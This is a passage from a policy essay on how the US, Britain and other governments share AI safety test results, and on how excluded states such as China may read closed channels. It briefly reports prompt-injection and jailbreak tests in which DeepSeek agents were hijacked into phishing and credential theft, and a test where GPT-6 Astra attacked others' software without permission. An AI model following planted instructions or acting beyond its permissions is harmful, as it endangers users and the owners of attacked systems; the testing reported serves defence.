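These reasons have different consequences for Britain. If the aim was to secure American systems first, British testers would only have to wait until the Americans had finished. But if the reason was that the companies are American, which will not change, it could justify putting Britain second every time or refusing it access altogether. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that President Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. British officials could reasonably have wondered whether he counted their institute among them.

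Nobody publicly cited AISI's incident as a reason, although it was a plausible one. The models had acted outside the institute's tests, and a cautious official might have wanted better security before sending it stronger models. AISI described its security improvements on October 1, after the request became public.

It is also unclear when the White House first made the request. Kommersant and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, both reported that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 because of the request. But Anthropic had already left AISI out by September 9, more than two weeks before Politico's report. Either the White House had asked privately much earlier, or Anthropic first acted for some other reason. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

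The dispute soon affected more than one model. On September 22, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that the companies did not object to the request.

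AISI kept some access to American models. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, it published test results on September 28 showing that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI may have supplied Astra before the White House made its request, so the test does not show that the company ignored the request.

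Britain's public response was restrained. An official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Privately, AI minister Kanishka Narayan lobbied to have access restored.

On October 11, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher wrote that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times. The reversal allowed developers to share models with Britain without going against the administration's wishes, but did not oblige them to do so.

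Britain does not seem to have softened its position on regulation in return. Butcher reported that Narayan was about to give a speech saying AI companies must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. The minister also planned to tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related security breaches. Trump, by contrast, has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

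### The European Union and other allies

Limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations excluded the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia as well as Britain. Earlier in the year, the U.S. government had ordered Anthropic not to release its latest models to any foreign national, with no exception for allies. According to press reports, the October reversal applied only to AISI. Other institutes could hope that Anthropic would widen access, but the company was coordinating that with the U.S. government, so both would have to agree.

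Skill at testing AI models does not bring access to them, as the EU's position shows. Its AI Office was one of only three network members to run the 2025 hacking tests, but those tests used openly available models. The EU's regulatory powers may also be of little use when a company offers a model only to American organisations.

Australia and Germany, which agreed earlier in 2026 to work with Britain on AI safety, may rely on it to share some of what it learns. When Britain's AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, it could not test the model, so Australia and Germany also lost the chance to hear British findings about it. A request to two American companies could therefore leave several allies with less information, even though the White House had not mentioned those other countries.

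Allies without early access still receive whatever the testers publish, and they can use the methods they helped develop in the joint tests. Kenya's institute contributed its own fraud tasks and its knowledge of Swahili, and in return learned how to run a better test. There is no public sign that it received a warning about an unreleased model.

### How much reassurance sharing creates

Sharing can reassure only a government that has doubts. Britain and the United States are already close intelligence partners, so British officials probably think it very unlikely that the United States intends to harm them, and another shared test result can't reassure them much. Japan or France may have more doubts about what the Americans know and withhold, but they also seem to receive less. If so, the United States shares the most with the allies that are least suspicious of it.

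Even close allies may worry that a partner will take advantage of them, especially in commerce. Britain might suspect the United States of using early access to help American companies, or of repairing American networks while leaving British ones exposed. Regular sharing could reduce that suspicion. But Britain has a new reason to worry when a senior official justifies putting it second by saying that the companies are American.

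British access is also insecure. The White House interrupted it with a request despite the 2024 memorandum between the two institutes, and the companies reportedly complied without objecting. If Washington can withdraw access this easily, Britain's access today is weak evidence that it will have access next year. But when the United States lets sharing continue even though it could easily stop it, British officials learn something about its current attitude.

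Losing access can also damage trust more than never having had it. Kenya learned little about American intentions in September because it had no comparable access to lose. Britain had arranged much of its testing around early access, then discovered that its closest ally could take it away. That would be a reason for British officials to trust the United States less, although the public evidence doesn't show how much their trust fell. They lobbied privately and got most of what they wanted, which may have restored some of that trust.

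A defender of allied channels could reply that cooperation matters most in a crisis, so everyday reassurance is the wrong measure. If a model helped criminals attack power stations in several countries, officials would have hours or days to act, and they would need to know whom to call and how far to trust a partner's numbers. The first joint test shows why practice helps. American, British and Singaporean experts met every week in October and November 2024, but still had to compare code and logs to explain a gap in school mathematics scores. By July 2026, the American and British institutes could publish a joint assessment of a new model within a week of its release. Their existing relationship may also have helped Britain regain access in October.

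This is a good reason to keep working together, but practice mainly speeds up cooperation that both governments already want. In September, the White House asked for American agencies to go first, despite two years of joint work. It would probably want the same in a crisis over an unreleased American model, when Britain would most need access. Allies can rely more on these habits when the danger comes from someone else, such as a criminal group or the developer of a Chinese open model.

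## How an excluded government interprets a closed channel

A government outside an allied channel usually knows that the members exchange findings, but not what those findings are. It has to guess the members' intentions from what it can see, such as which agencies take part and whether anyone warns it about a danger. Political scientists have spent decades studying how governments make such guesses, mostly about armies and alliances.

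### Defensive steps that look threatening

The standard account of the security dilemma comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others can't be sure of its motives, so they take precautions, which alarm the first state in turn. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, explains how this "spiral" can turn states that want only security into competitors. New weapons can start a spiral, and so can new alliances, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*

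Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortified border worries neighbours less than a column of tanks because fortifications can't be used to invade. A detailed report on an AI model's hacking skill is more like the tanks, because an outsider who learned that two governments had exchanged it could not tell whether they meant to fix the flaws it describes or exploit them.

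A newly found software flaw favours attackers at first and defenders later. On the day testers find it, an attacker needs only one vulnerable computer, while defenders have to protect all of theirs. Once everyone has installed the repair, the flaw is nearly worthless to attackers. A closed exchange should therefore worry an outsider most in the first days or weeks, when the members could be repairing their own systems or attacking someone else's. Sharing advice on how to translate test questions into Swahili does not raise this fear.

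### Why allies make reassurance harder

Members of a channel have to think about each other as well as the outsider. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described a government as playing two games at once, one with its allies and one with its adversary, where a move in one game can do damage in the other. With its allies, it fears abandonment, where they fail to support it, and entrapment, where they drag it into a conflict of their own. With its adversary, it has to choose between firmness, which may provoke, and conciliation, which may look like weakness.

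Snyder's main historical case is the decade before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that Germany felt encircled and that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking it. In Snyder's account, Grey could do little about this because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

A British official who wanted to warn China about a dangerous American model would face a similar problem. Originator control might require the official to get American consent. Even without that rule, the official would have to consider how Washington might react, and in September 2026 the White House showed how quickly it could interrupt British access to new models. Keeping quiet would protect the alliance but make Chinese officials more suspicious.

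Snyder thought that two dominant powers could conciliate each other more easily than the rivals of 1914 could, because neither depended so heavily on its allies. If the rivalry over AI is mainly between the United States and China, the United States, which also has the most safety findings to share, can share some with China without much fear that Britain or Japan will leave the alliance.

Snyder also noted that governments can't send very different messages to allies and adversaries, because messages leak. In AI policy, many messages are already public. For example, Chinese officials could read NIST's statement that it wanted the international network to "counter authoritarian influence", a phrase that may have pleased members of Congress.

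### What an outsider may fear

If Chinese officials learn that Britain and the United States have exchanged a report on a new model, they may worry about what it contains. If the model can break into a type of hospital computer that China also uses, Chinese patients are in danger whatever the two governments intend. An early warning would help protect them, even without including details of the attack.

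The excluded government may also worry about what the two allied governments will do with the report. An intelligence service could use the flaw before anyone repairs it, or a trade ministry could use the scores to decide which chips to keep from Chinese companies. A warning would be some evidence against the worst of these fears, but the allies could still use a different flaw that they had kept to themselves.

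Exclusion can also be insulting, because it may suggest that the members don't consider the outsider's experts worth consulting or its people's safety worth much trouble. India has less reason than China to expect an attack using the members' findings, yet Indian officials might still resent AI testing rules that other governments wrote. A seat in a working group could ease that resentment, but it would not make a hospital's vulnerable computer any safer.

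Governments sometimes try to reassure an excluded state by addressing the wrong concern. For example, inviting Chinese scientists to help design a test of general knowledge would give them some standing, but they would learn almost nothing about how the NSA uses its own findings.

### How much exclusion should change a government's mind

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the American political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how governments judge each other's intentions. Slantchev observed in a review of the book that scholars usually assume each state does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Kydd instead allowed for states that prefer to cooperate if the other side does too. A state cannot see which kind it is dealing with, but it can learn from costly signals, which are actions that a state looking for advantage would be unwilling to take.

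Kydd's paper on NATO, *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, in a collection edited by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, discusses the idea that joining an institution requires more of applicants when its members are less sure what other states want. An applicant that meets the requirements signals that the members have reason to trust it. But a state with no route to membership can't prove itself this way, however much it would be willing to do.

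Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the outsider's reasoning more precise. Let A mean that the members mainly seek advantage, D that they mainly seek protection, and E whatever the outsider has just observed. Then:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | D) × P(D)]

P(A) is the outsider's estimate, before the observation, of the probability that the members are seeking advantage, and P(A | E) is its estimate afterwards. P(E | A) is how likely the observation would be if the members were seeking advantage. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured how officials in China or anywhere else think about these channels.

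Suppose an outside government initially thinks there is a 0.40 probability that the members mainly seek advantage and a 0.60 probability that they mainly seek protection. Members seeking advantage would exclude it with a probability of 0.95. Members seeking protection would exclude it with a probability of 0.80, because they would fear leaks and misuse. The total probability of exclusion is therefore (0.95 × 0.40) + (0.80 × 0.60) = 0.38 + 0.48 = 0.86. Once the government is excluded, its estimate that the members mainly seek advantage rises from 0.40 to 0.38 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.44.

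Now suppose the members learn of a danger to the outsider's hospitals. Governments seeking advantage would withhold the warning with probability 0.90. Governments seeking protection would withhold it with probability 0.30, because sick people in another country don't threaten them and an attack could spread. Every row of the table starts from 0.40.

| What the outsider observes | Probability if members seek advantage | Probability if members seek protection | New estimate that they seek advantage |
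|---|---|---|---|
| Members exclude it from the channel | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Members admit it to the channel | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Members withhold a warning about its hospitals | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Members pass the warning on | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Exclusion barely changes a government's estimate of whether the allies are seeking an advantage, because allies with no such aim would exclude it too. Evidence is informative only if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Governments seeking an advantage are three times as likely as others to withhold a warning, but only about 1.2 times as likely to exclude a non-ally. For the same reason, an invitation, which hardly anyone expects, would reassure the excluded government more than exclusion alarms it.

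The outsider's interpretation therefore depends heavily on what it is excluded from. Governments seeking protection have a good reason to keep a working attack from China, but much less reason to keep China out of a discussion about how to score a mathematics test. If the probability that such governments would exclude it from this harmless work is only 0.30, exclusion would raise the outsider's estimate from 0.40 to about 0.68. A rule that excludes a country from everything could do more damage than one that excludes it only from dangerous details, while protecting few additional secrets.

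An outsider also has to find out that a warning was missing. It learns little from ordinary silence, because usually there is nothing to report. If the chance of a danger to its hospitals in a given period were only 10%, and the members never raised false alarms, silence would raise its estimate from 0.40 to about 0.42. The estimate rises more later, for instance when criminals attack the hospitals in May and the outsider learns from a published report that the allies had known of the flaw since March. Members of a channel may therefore believe for months that secrecy has done them no harm.

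If officials treat each exclusion as fresh evidence, five exclusions would raise the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.61, assuming each is as informative as the first. Counting them separately is usually a mistake. If a single policy of caution explains why China is outside five channels, the fifth exclusion adds almost no new evidence. But an official in Beijing who sees a growing list of allied agreements may not correct for this.

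An obvious weakness of the model is that governments can seek both advantage and protection. An American agency might sincerely want to protect hospitals and also want American companies to stay ahead. The excluded government would then have to estimate how the agency behaves when the two aims conflict. A warning about hospitals is useful evidence here too, because the sender gives up something it could have used.

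### Weighing the gains against the losses

Reassurance among members and suspicion among excluded governments can be roughly compared on one scale, with arbitrary units. For each pair of governments, the score is the change in mistrust multiplied by how much harm mistrust between them could do. Mistrust here means the probability that one government assigns to the other seeking advantage.

Suppose a channel lowers mistrust by 0.05 in each of three allied pairs, and each pair has stakes of 10. The gain is 3 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. The rival's mistrust rises by 0.042, the unrounded effect of expected exclusion, and the loss is that increase multiplied by the stakes of the relationship with the rival. The channel does more harm than good if those stakes are above about 36. At stakes of 100 the loss is 4.2, and at stakes of 20 it is 0.84.

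Either figure for the stakes is defensible. Most of the world's leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so a misjudgement during an AI emergency could be catastrophic. This supports a figure of 100 or more. But deterrence and trade may keep relations stable whatever officials think of a testing agreement, in which case 20 may be too high. The allied gain is also uncertain. Britain already trusts the United States a good deal, so its mistrust could fall by well under 0.05.

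The members' conduct matters more than the choice of stakes. If the rival discovers that they withheld the hospital warning, its mistrust rises by 0.27, a loss of about 5.3 even at the lower stakes of 20. If they share the warning, its mistrust falls by 0.31, a gain of about 6.3 at the lower stakes and 31 at the higher.

These calculations compare the world with the channel to the world just before it existed, which may be the wrong comparison. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) found in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement* that most scholars debating whether NATO should have admitted eastern European countries had concentrated on single questions, such as whether enlargement ruined relations with Russia. They argued that any verdict depends on what would have happened without enlargement.

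Allies could instead share nothing, but they would lose the 1.5 and practical benefits that the sum leaves out, such as earlier repairs to their own networks. They might also regain little of the rival's trust, because a channel does little damage when everyone already assumes it exists. American and British signals intelligence agencies have worked together since the 1940s, and Chinese officials would probably not believe an announcement that they had stopped exchanging findings about AI.

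Another option is to share everything with everyone. In the table, admitting the rival would cut its mistrust from 0.40 to 0.14, which is worth about 26 at stakes of 100. But the rival's intelligence service would also receive working attacks, a harm the model does not include. Developers might respond by telling the institutes less, leaving fewer findings to share. A closed channel is worse for trust than open sharing but probably better for security.

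Mistrust can also rise without changing what anyone does. Suppose China will take part in an incident channel with the United States as long as its estimate stays below 0.50. Exclusion, which raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.44, would then not change its conduct, and the loss of 4.2 would not occur. A withheld warning would push the estimate above 0.50. If China had started at 0.48, though, the same expected exclusion would have raised its estimate to 0.52, and trivial evidence would have ended the cooperation.

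Jervis's work suggests that cooperation is more likely when being exploited would do little harm and when both sides would suffer badly without it. A government might accept a telephone line for AI emergencies even from a rival it deeply mistrusts, because the line risks little and a misunderstanding could do serious harm. It would need far more trust before letting that rival test its unreleased models.

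Suspicion can have some good effects. A Chinese government that expected no warnings from abroad might spend more on testing models and protecting its hospitals. But the same testing skills could help it attack other countries, which might make the Americans more suspicious of China.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

The probabilities in the model depend on what else the outsider knows about the members. The outsider could easily see an institute as protective if it only looked for dangers in its own country's AI models. But the American institute also evaluates Chinese companies' products, and the US government has described this work as part of a contest.

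In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". CAISI did the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish research on leading Chinese models. CAISI is also responsible for tracking how widely people use foreign systems and the state of international competition.

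Some of the results would matter to anyone responsible for security, including someone choosing a model for a hospital in the United States or China. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and stole login details. When the testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

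Other results had more to do with commerce and politics. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. In December 2025 it gave another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, a "CCP alignment score", according to NIST. A Chinese official would have trouble seeing a price comparison as a safety finding, though propaganda in a widely used product may be a real concern for a government.

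CAISI's later work was more restrained in tone but still measured where Chinese models stood in the race with American ones. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models about two months old. CAISI chose its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worst, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its own set-up. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which an institute intent on promoting American products could have left out.

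Britain has joined in part of this work. When the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, NIST included a chart of the most capable American and Chinese models over time. Such a chart is useful for trade policy as well as defence. Two allies had pooled their expertise to measure a rival's progress, and Chinese officials could fairly ask what they said about it in private.

The British institute, AISI, gives a more neutral reason for testing Chinese models. It picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open model at hacking, a standard that an American open model could also have met. CAISI's instructions, by contrast, name China. According to NIST, CAISI's successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still has the task of assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems.

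Chinese developers get some benefit from these evaluations, since CAISI published its main findings and DeepSeek learned from them that its agents were easy to hijack. But the allies can learn more about China's models than China can learn about theirs. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and examine it without permission, whereas the strongest American models are closed, and American companies give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards that no Chinese institute receives.

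Members of Congress have tied sharing with allies even more closely to competition. In a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing threat information and working with allies. Its recommendations begin with a call to "build the American alternative", and the report has a classified annex. Chinese readers were already suspicious of such proposals. In September the website Huxiu published a translation of an American think tank's report that urged coordination with allies and security assessments of major Chinese models within 72 hours. In their introduction, Huxiu's editors called the report's security arguments a way to lobby for suppressing China.

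In the model, this record makes it less likely that a purely protective government would act as the United States does. It is weaker evidence about the network's other members. Kenya and Singapore have no comparable mandate to study an adversary, so an outsider would be wrong to judge them by Lutnick's words. It might do so anyway, because it can't see what each member receives.

### Ties to intelligence agencies

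The same doubt is stronger when intelligence agencies are involved, because stealing secrets is part of their job. The NSA both protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones. In August 2026 it took a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

According to Defense One (2026), NSA "access" to a model could mean using it through a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. The NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, did not say which models the agency used or whether it had seen any before release. Officials had spent months discussing what part the agency should play in making American AI more competitive. An outsider would find evidence in that account both that the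 agency wanted models for safety and that it wanted them for advantage.

The ties extend beyond the NSA. In a June 2026 memo, the president told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The same companies supply models to the American institute, so a foreign government can't easily tell whether what a company learns from a safety test stays with the testers.

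In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

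The NSA helped write that advisory and belongs to CAISI's national-security taskforce, though CAISI itself was not an author. If a member of that taskforce later offered China a warning about a dangerous model, Chinese officials would remember the accusation and might suspect that the warning was meant to slow their companies down.

Intelligence agencies have expert hackers, secure computers and knowledge of what real attackers are doing, so a civilian institute that worked without them might miss the most serious dangers. But their involvement makes it harder for the institute to persuade a rival that it only wants to prevent accidents.

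### If rivals assume the worst anyway

A defender of closed channels could answer that China already assumes the United States and its allies seek advantage, so excluding it does the allies no harm and generosity would not help them. Snyder's footnotes contain a historical parallel. The usual story of 1914 is of a spiral that nobody wanted, but some historians have concluded that Germany did want war. If so, no amount of reassurance from Grey would have been enough, and some of it might have looked like weakness.

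The first half of this argument is sound, because a government that is already very suspicious has little room to become more so. If the outsider starts with an estimate of 0.90 rather than 0.40, and the other probabilities are the same as before, exclusion raises the estimate only to 0.91 and a withheld warning raises it only to 0.96.

A government that already expects the worst can still become much less suspicious. If the members pass on the warning about its hospitals, its estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.56. The more certain it was, the more an act that contradicts its view should surprise it. So the assumption that China expects the worst is a good reason to think that exclusion does little further harm, but it doesn't make a good case for withholding warnings.

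But a deeply suspicious government might think that the allies had disclosed a minor flaw to look honest while keeping a more useful one secret, or had sent the warning to see how China would respond. If it believed that governments seeking advantage would send such a warning half the time, instead of one time in ten, its estimate would fall only from 0.90 to about 0.87.

That is why Kydd's point about costly signals is important. A government gives up nothing by warning others about a flaw that everyone has already repaired, so a suspicious recipient can ignore the warning. It does give up something of value if it could still have exploited the flaw. Chinese engineers could check such a warning on their own computers within hours, without trusting anyone in Washington, and repair the hospitals' systems even if their leaders never decided why the Americans had told them.

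## What China and other excluded governments say and build

Chinese officials objected to "exclusive groups" in AI before Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Their main complaint, then as now, was that such groups hold back other countries' AI industries. Few Chinese statements concern safety findings, so they are weak evidence of how much Beijing worries about allies sharing those findings only with each other. China has also set up two organisations of its own, though it had other reasons to want both.

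### Official statements since 2023

President Xi Jinping announced China's plan for governing AI on October 18, 2023. The plan, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. These complaints apply much more to limits on chip sales than to private test reports.

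In the initiative, the government called on all countries to exchange more information on governing AI, assess risks, and share best practices. This comes closer to safety findings than its other requests, but the government did not specify what kinds of information it meant.

Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports that the signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Six months later, other governments founded the network of AI safety institutes in Seoul without China, and Chinese officials could have reminded them of that promise.

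In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to the news story *China calls for global AI cooperation*. Li cited a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent as obstacles.

Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*, Xi (2026) said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which is more a criticism of the United States than of a group of allies. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is the closest of any official wording to an objection to allied channels, because governments usually cite national security when they withhold a finding. But they also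 cite it when they restrict chips or ban Chinese products, and Xi did not say which of these he objected to.

Xi also called for early warning and emergency response systems, but did not say whether one country should warn another. Neither the 2023 initiative nor this speech mentions test results or incident reports that allied governments share only with each other.

That silence doesn't prove Beijing is indifferent. Xi was speaking partly to developing countries whose support China wanted, and a minister from Laos or Pakistan probably worries more about the price of computing power than about who has read an NSA report. Chinese intelligence officials may worry a good deal about such reports and have no reason to say so publicly.

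### What Chinese scholars want

Scholars at Chinese universities have been more specific. Their views are not government policy, although they help shape the debate in China, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It summarises three conditions for cooperation with the United States that Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026:

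- **Reciprocity:** Both countries should exchange information on safety incidents, methods of evaluating models and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. China would not accept a passive place in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".
- **Bounded scope:** They should concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
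- **Openness:** AI governance should include developing countries and must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

Cai's first condition is unusual because it deals with the kind of information that safety institutes exchange. She wants Chinese experts to help decide what counts as a dangerous result, and she expects China to supply findings as well as receive them. So if American officials sent China an occasional warning, or published another evaluation of a Chinese model, Cai could still object that the United States had chosen the tests and the terms.

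Her other two conditions can conflict. Two governments could discuss cyberattacks more safely if they kept everyone else out, but officials in Jakarta might then see them as the closed club that Cai warns against. Some Chinese experts would accept such a club. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, argued in the same week that only China and the United States had the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance.

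Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, thinks distrust makes contact more necessary. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes how an accident could turn into a crisis. An AI system might raise a false alarm or launch a cyberattack that nobody ordered. If the other government had little time and already expected the worst, it might treat the event as deliberate and retaliate.

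Xiao proposes that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts, and that technical experts meet regularly to compare evaluation methods and incident reporting. She also wants a way for each side to notify the other about vulnerabilities in AI systems. Researchers from the two countries now have few chances to meet, and Xiao wants them to be able to talk without fearing that doing so will make later travel harder. She does not ask for China to join the allied institutes' network, and none of her proposals would require it.

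She criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls. She also criticises Beijing for calling for technical talks without publishing an agenda. As a result, the Americans have shaped many of the proposals.

Her account of the growing mistrust includes the China National Vulnerability Database's report of what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. American officials had reason to wonder whether the finding was a genuine warning or an attempt to gain a commercial advantage, much as Chinese officials could wonder about CAISI's reports on DeepSeek.

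In recent public remarks on artificial general intelligence cited by Xiao, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, both emphasised safety evaluation and responsible release. In Xiao's summary, neither complains about being cut off from foreign test results.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China presented its own version of a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions. DigiChina lists them as Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two bodies linked to the industry ministry.

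The association exists mainly to deal with foreigners. It described its role on its English-only website as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions around the world, and the organisers in Paris presented it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. As of June 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for CnAISDA. Britain, by comparison, gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA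 did not test models itself, but some of its members did. They tested for risks ranging from text that damages China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals.

A foreign institute wanting to exchange findings would therefore probably have to work with one of the coalition's members, which an American institute would find difficult. The U.S. government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The China Center for Information Industry Development, one of the two ministry bodies, also works for the military industry. American officials could have as much trouble telling safety work from military work in this coalition as Chinese officials have with CAISI's taskforce.

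It is also unclear how far the association can speak for the Chinese government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues found similar claims by its leaders credible but could not establish which part of the government supported it.

At the launch, CnAISDA circulated a document that comes closer than Xi's speeches to asking for safety findings. It proposes that research institutions, companies and governments share more information, and it calls for an international exchange of safety research and technical tools. It also proposes that the world keep "abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems". In 2025 that would have meant learning more about unreleased American models, though the proposal would also cover Chinese ones.

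In the English version, the association wants scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, but in the Chinese version it wants early warning of the systems themselves. The Chinese version is more demanding, because governments could agree on a threshold and never tell each other when a model had crossed it.

Chinese institutions already had some contact with the allied institutes. Individual Chinese experts joined parts of the network's first meeting in San Francisco, according to DigiChina. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. These contacts probably helped Chinese experts understand how the institutes work, but there is no public sign that China received sensitive findings through them.

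### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Li proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

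The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to the German broadcaster DW. Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia were among the Asian signatories. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, Xinhua reported. The ministry was still working to get the organisation running.

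Xinhua, which is China's state news agency, reported three priorities in July:

- helping developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation;
- matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects;
- supporting the United Nations and a "just and equitable" system for governing AI.

RCC, a regional communications body for former Soviet states, gives a more technical list of functions. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) mentions common technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source software.

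Neither list includes exchanging test results or warnings about dangerous models. Members will share best practices, which could include advice on safety, but WAICO does not look like a rival channel for safety findings. Tanzania, for example, may get training for its engineers but no warning from Beijing if a Chinese laboratory discovers that its new model can hack into banks.

Joining also commits a government to very little. According to Xinhua, members can still work with countries outside the organisation, and it will not unnecessarily limit their AI development. These terms make joining easy, so a signature is weak evidence that a government has sided with China.

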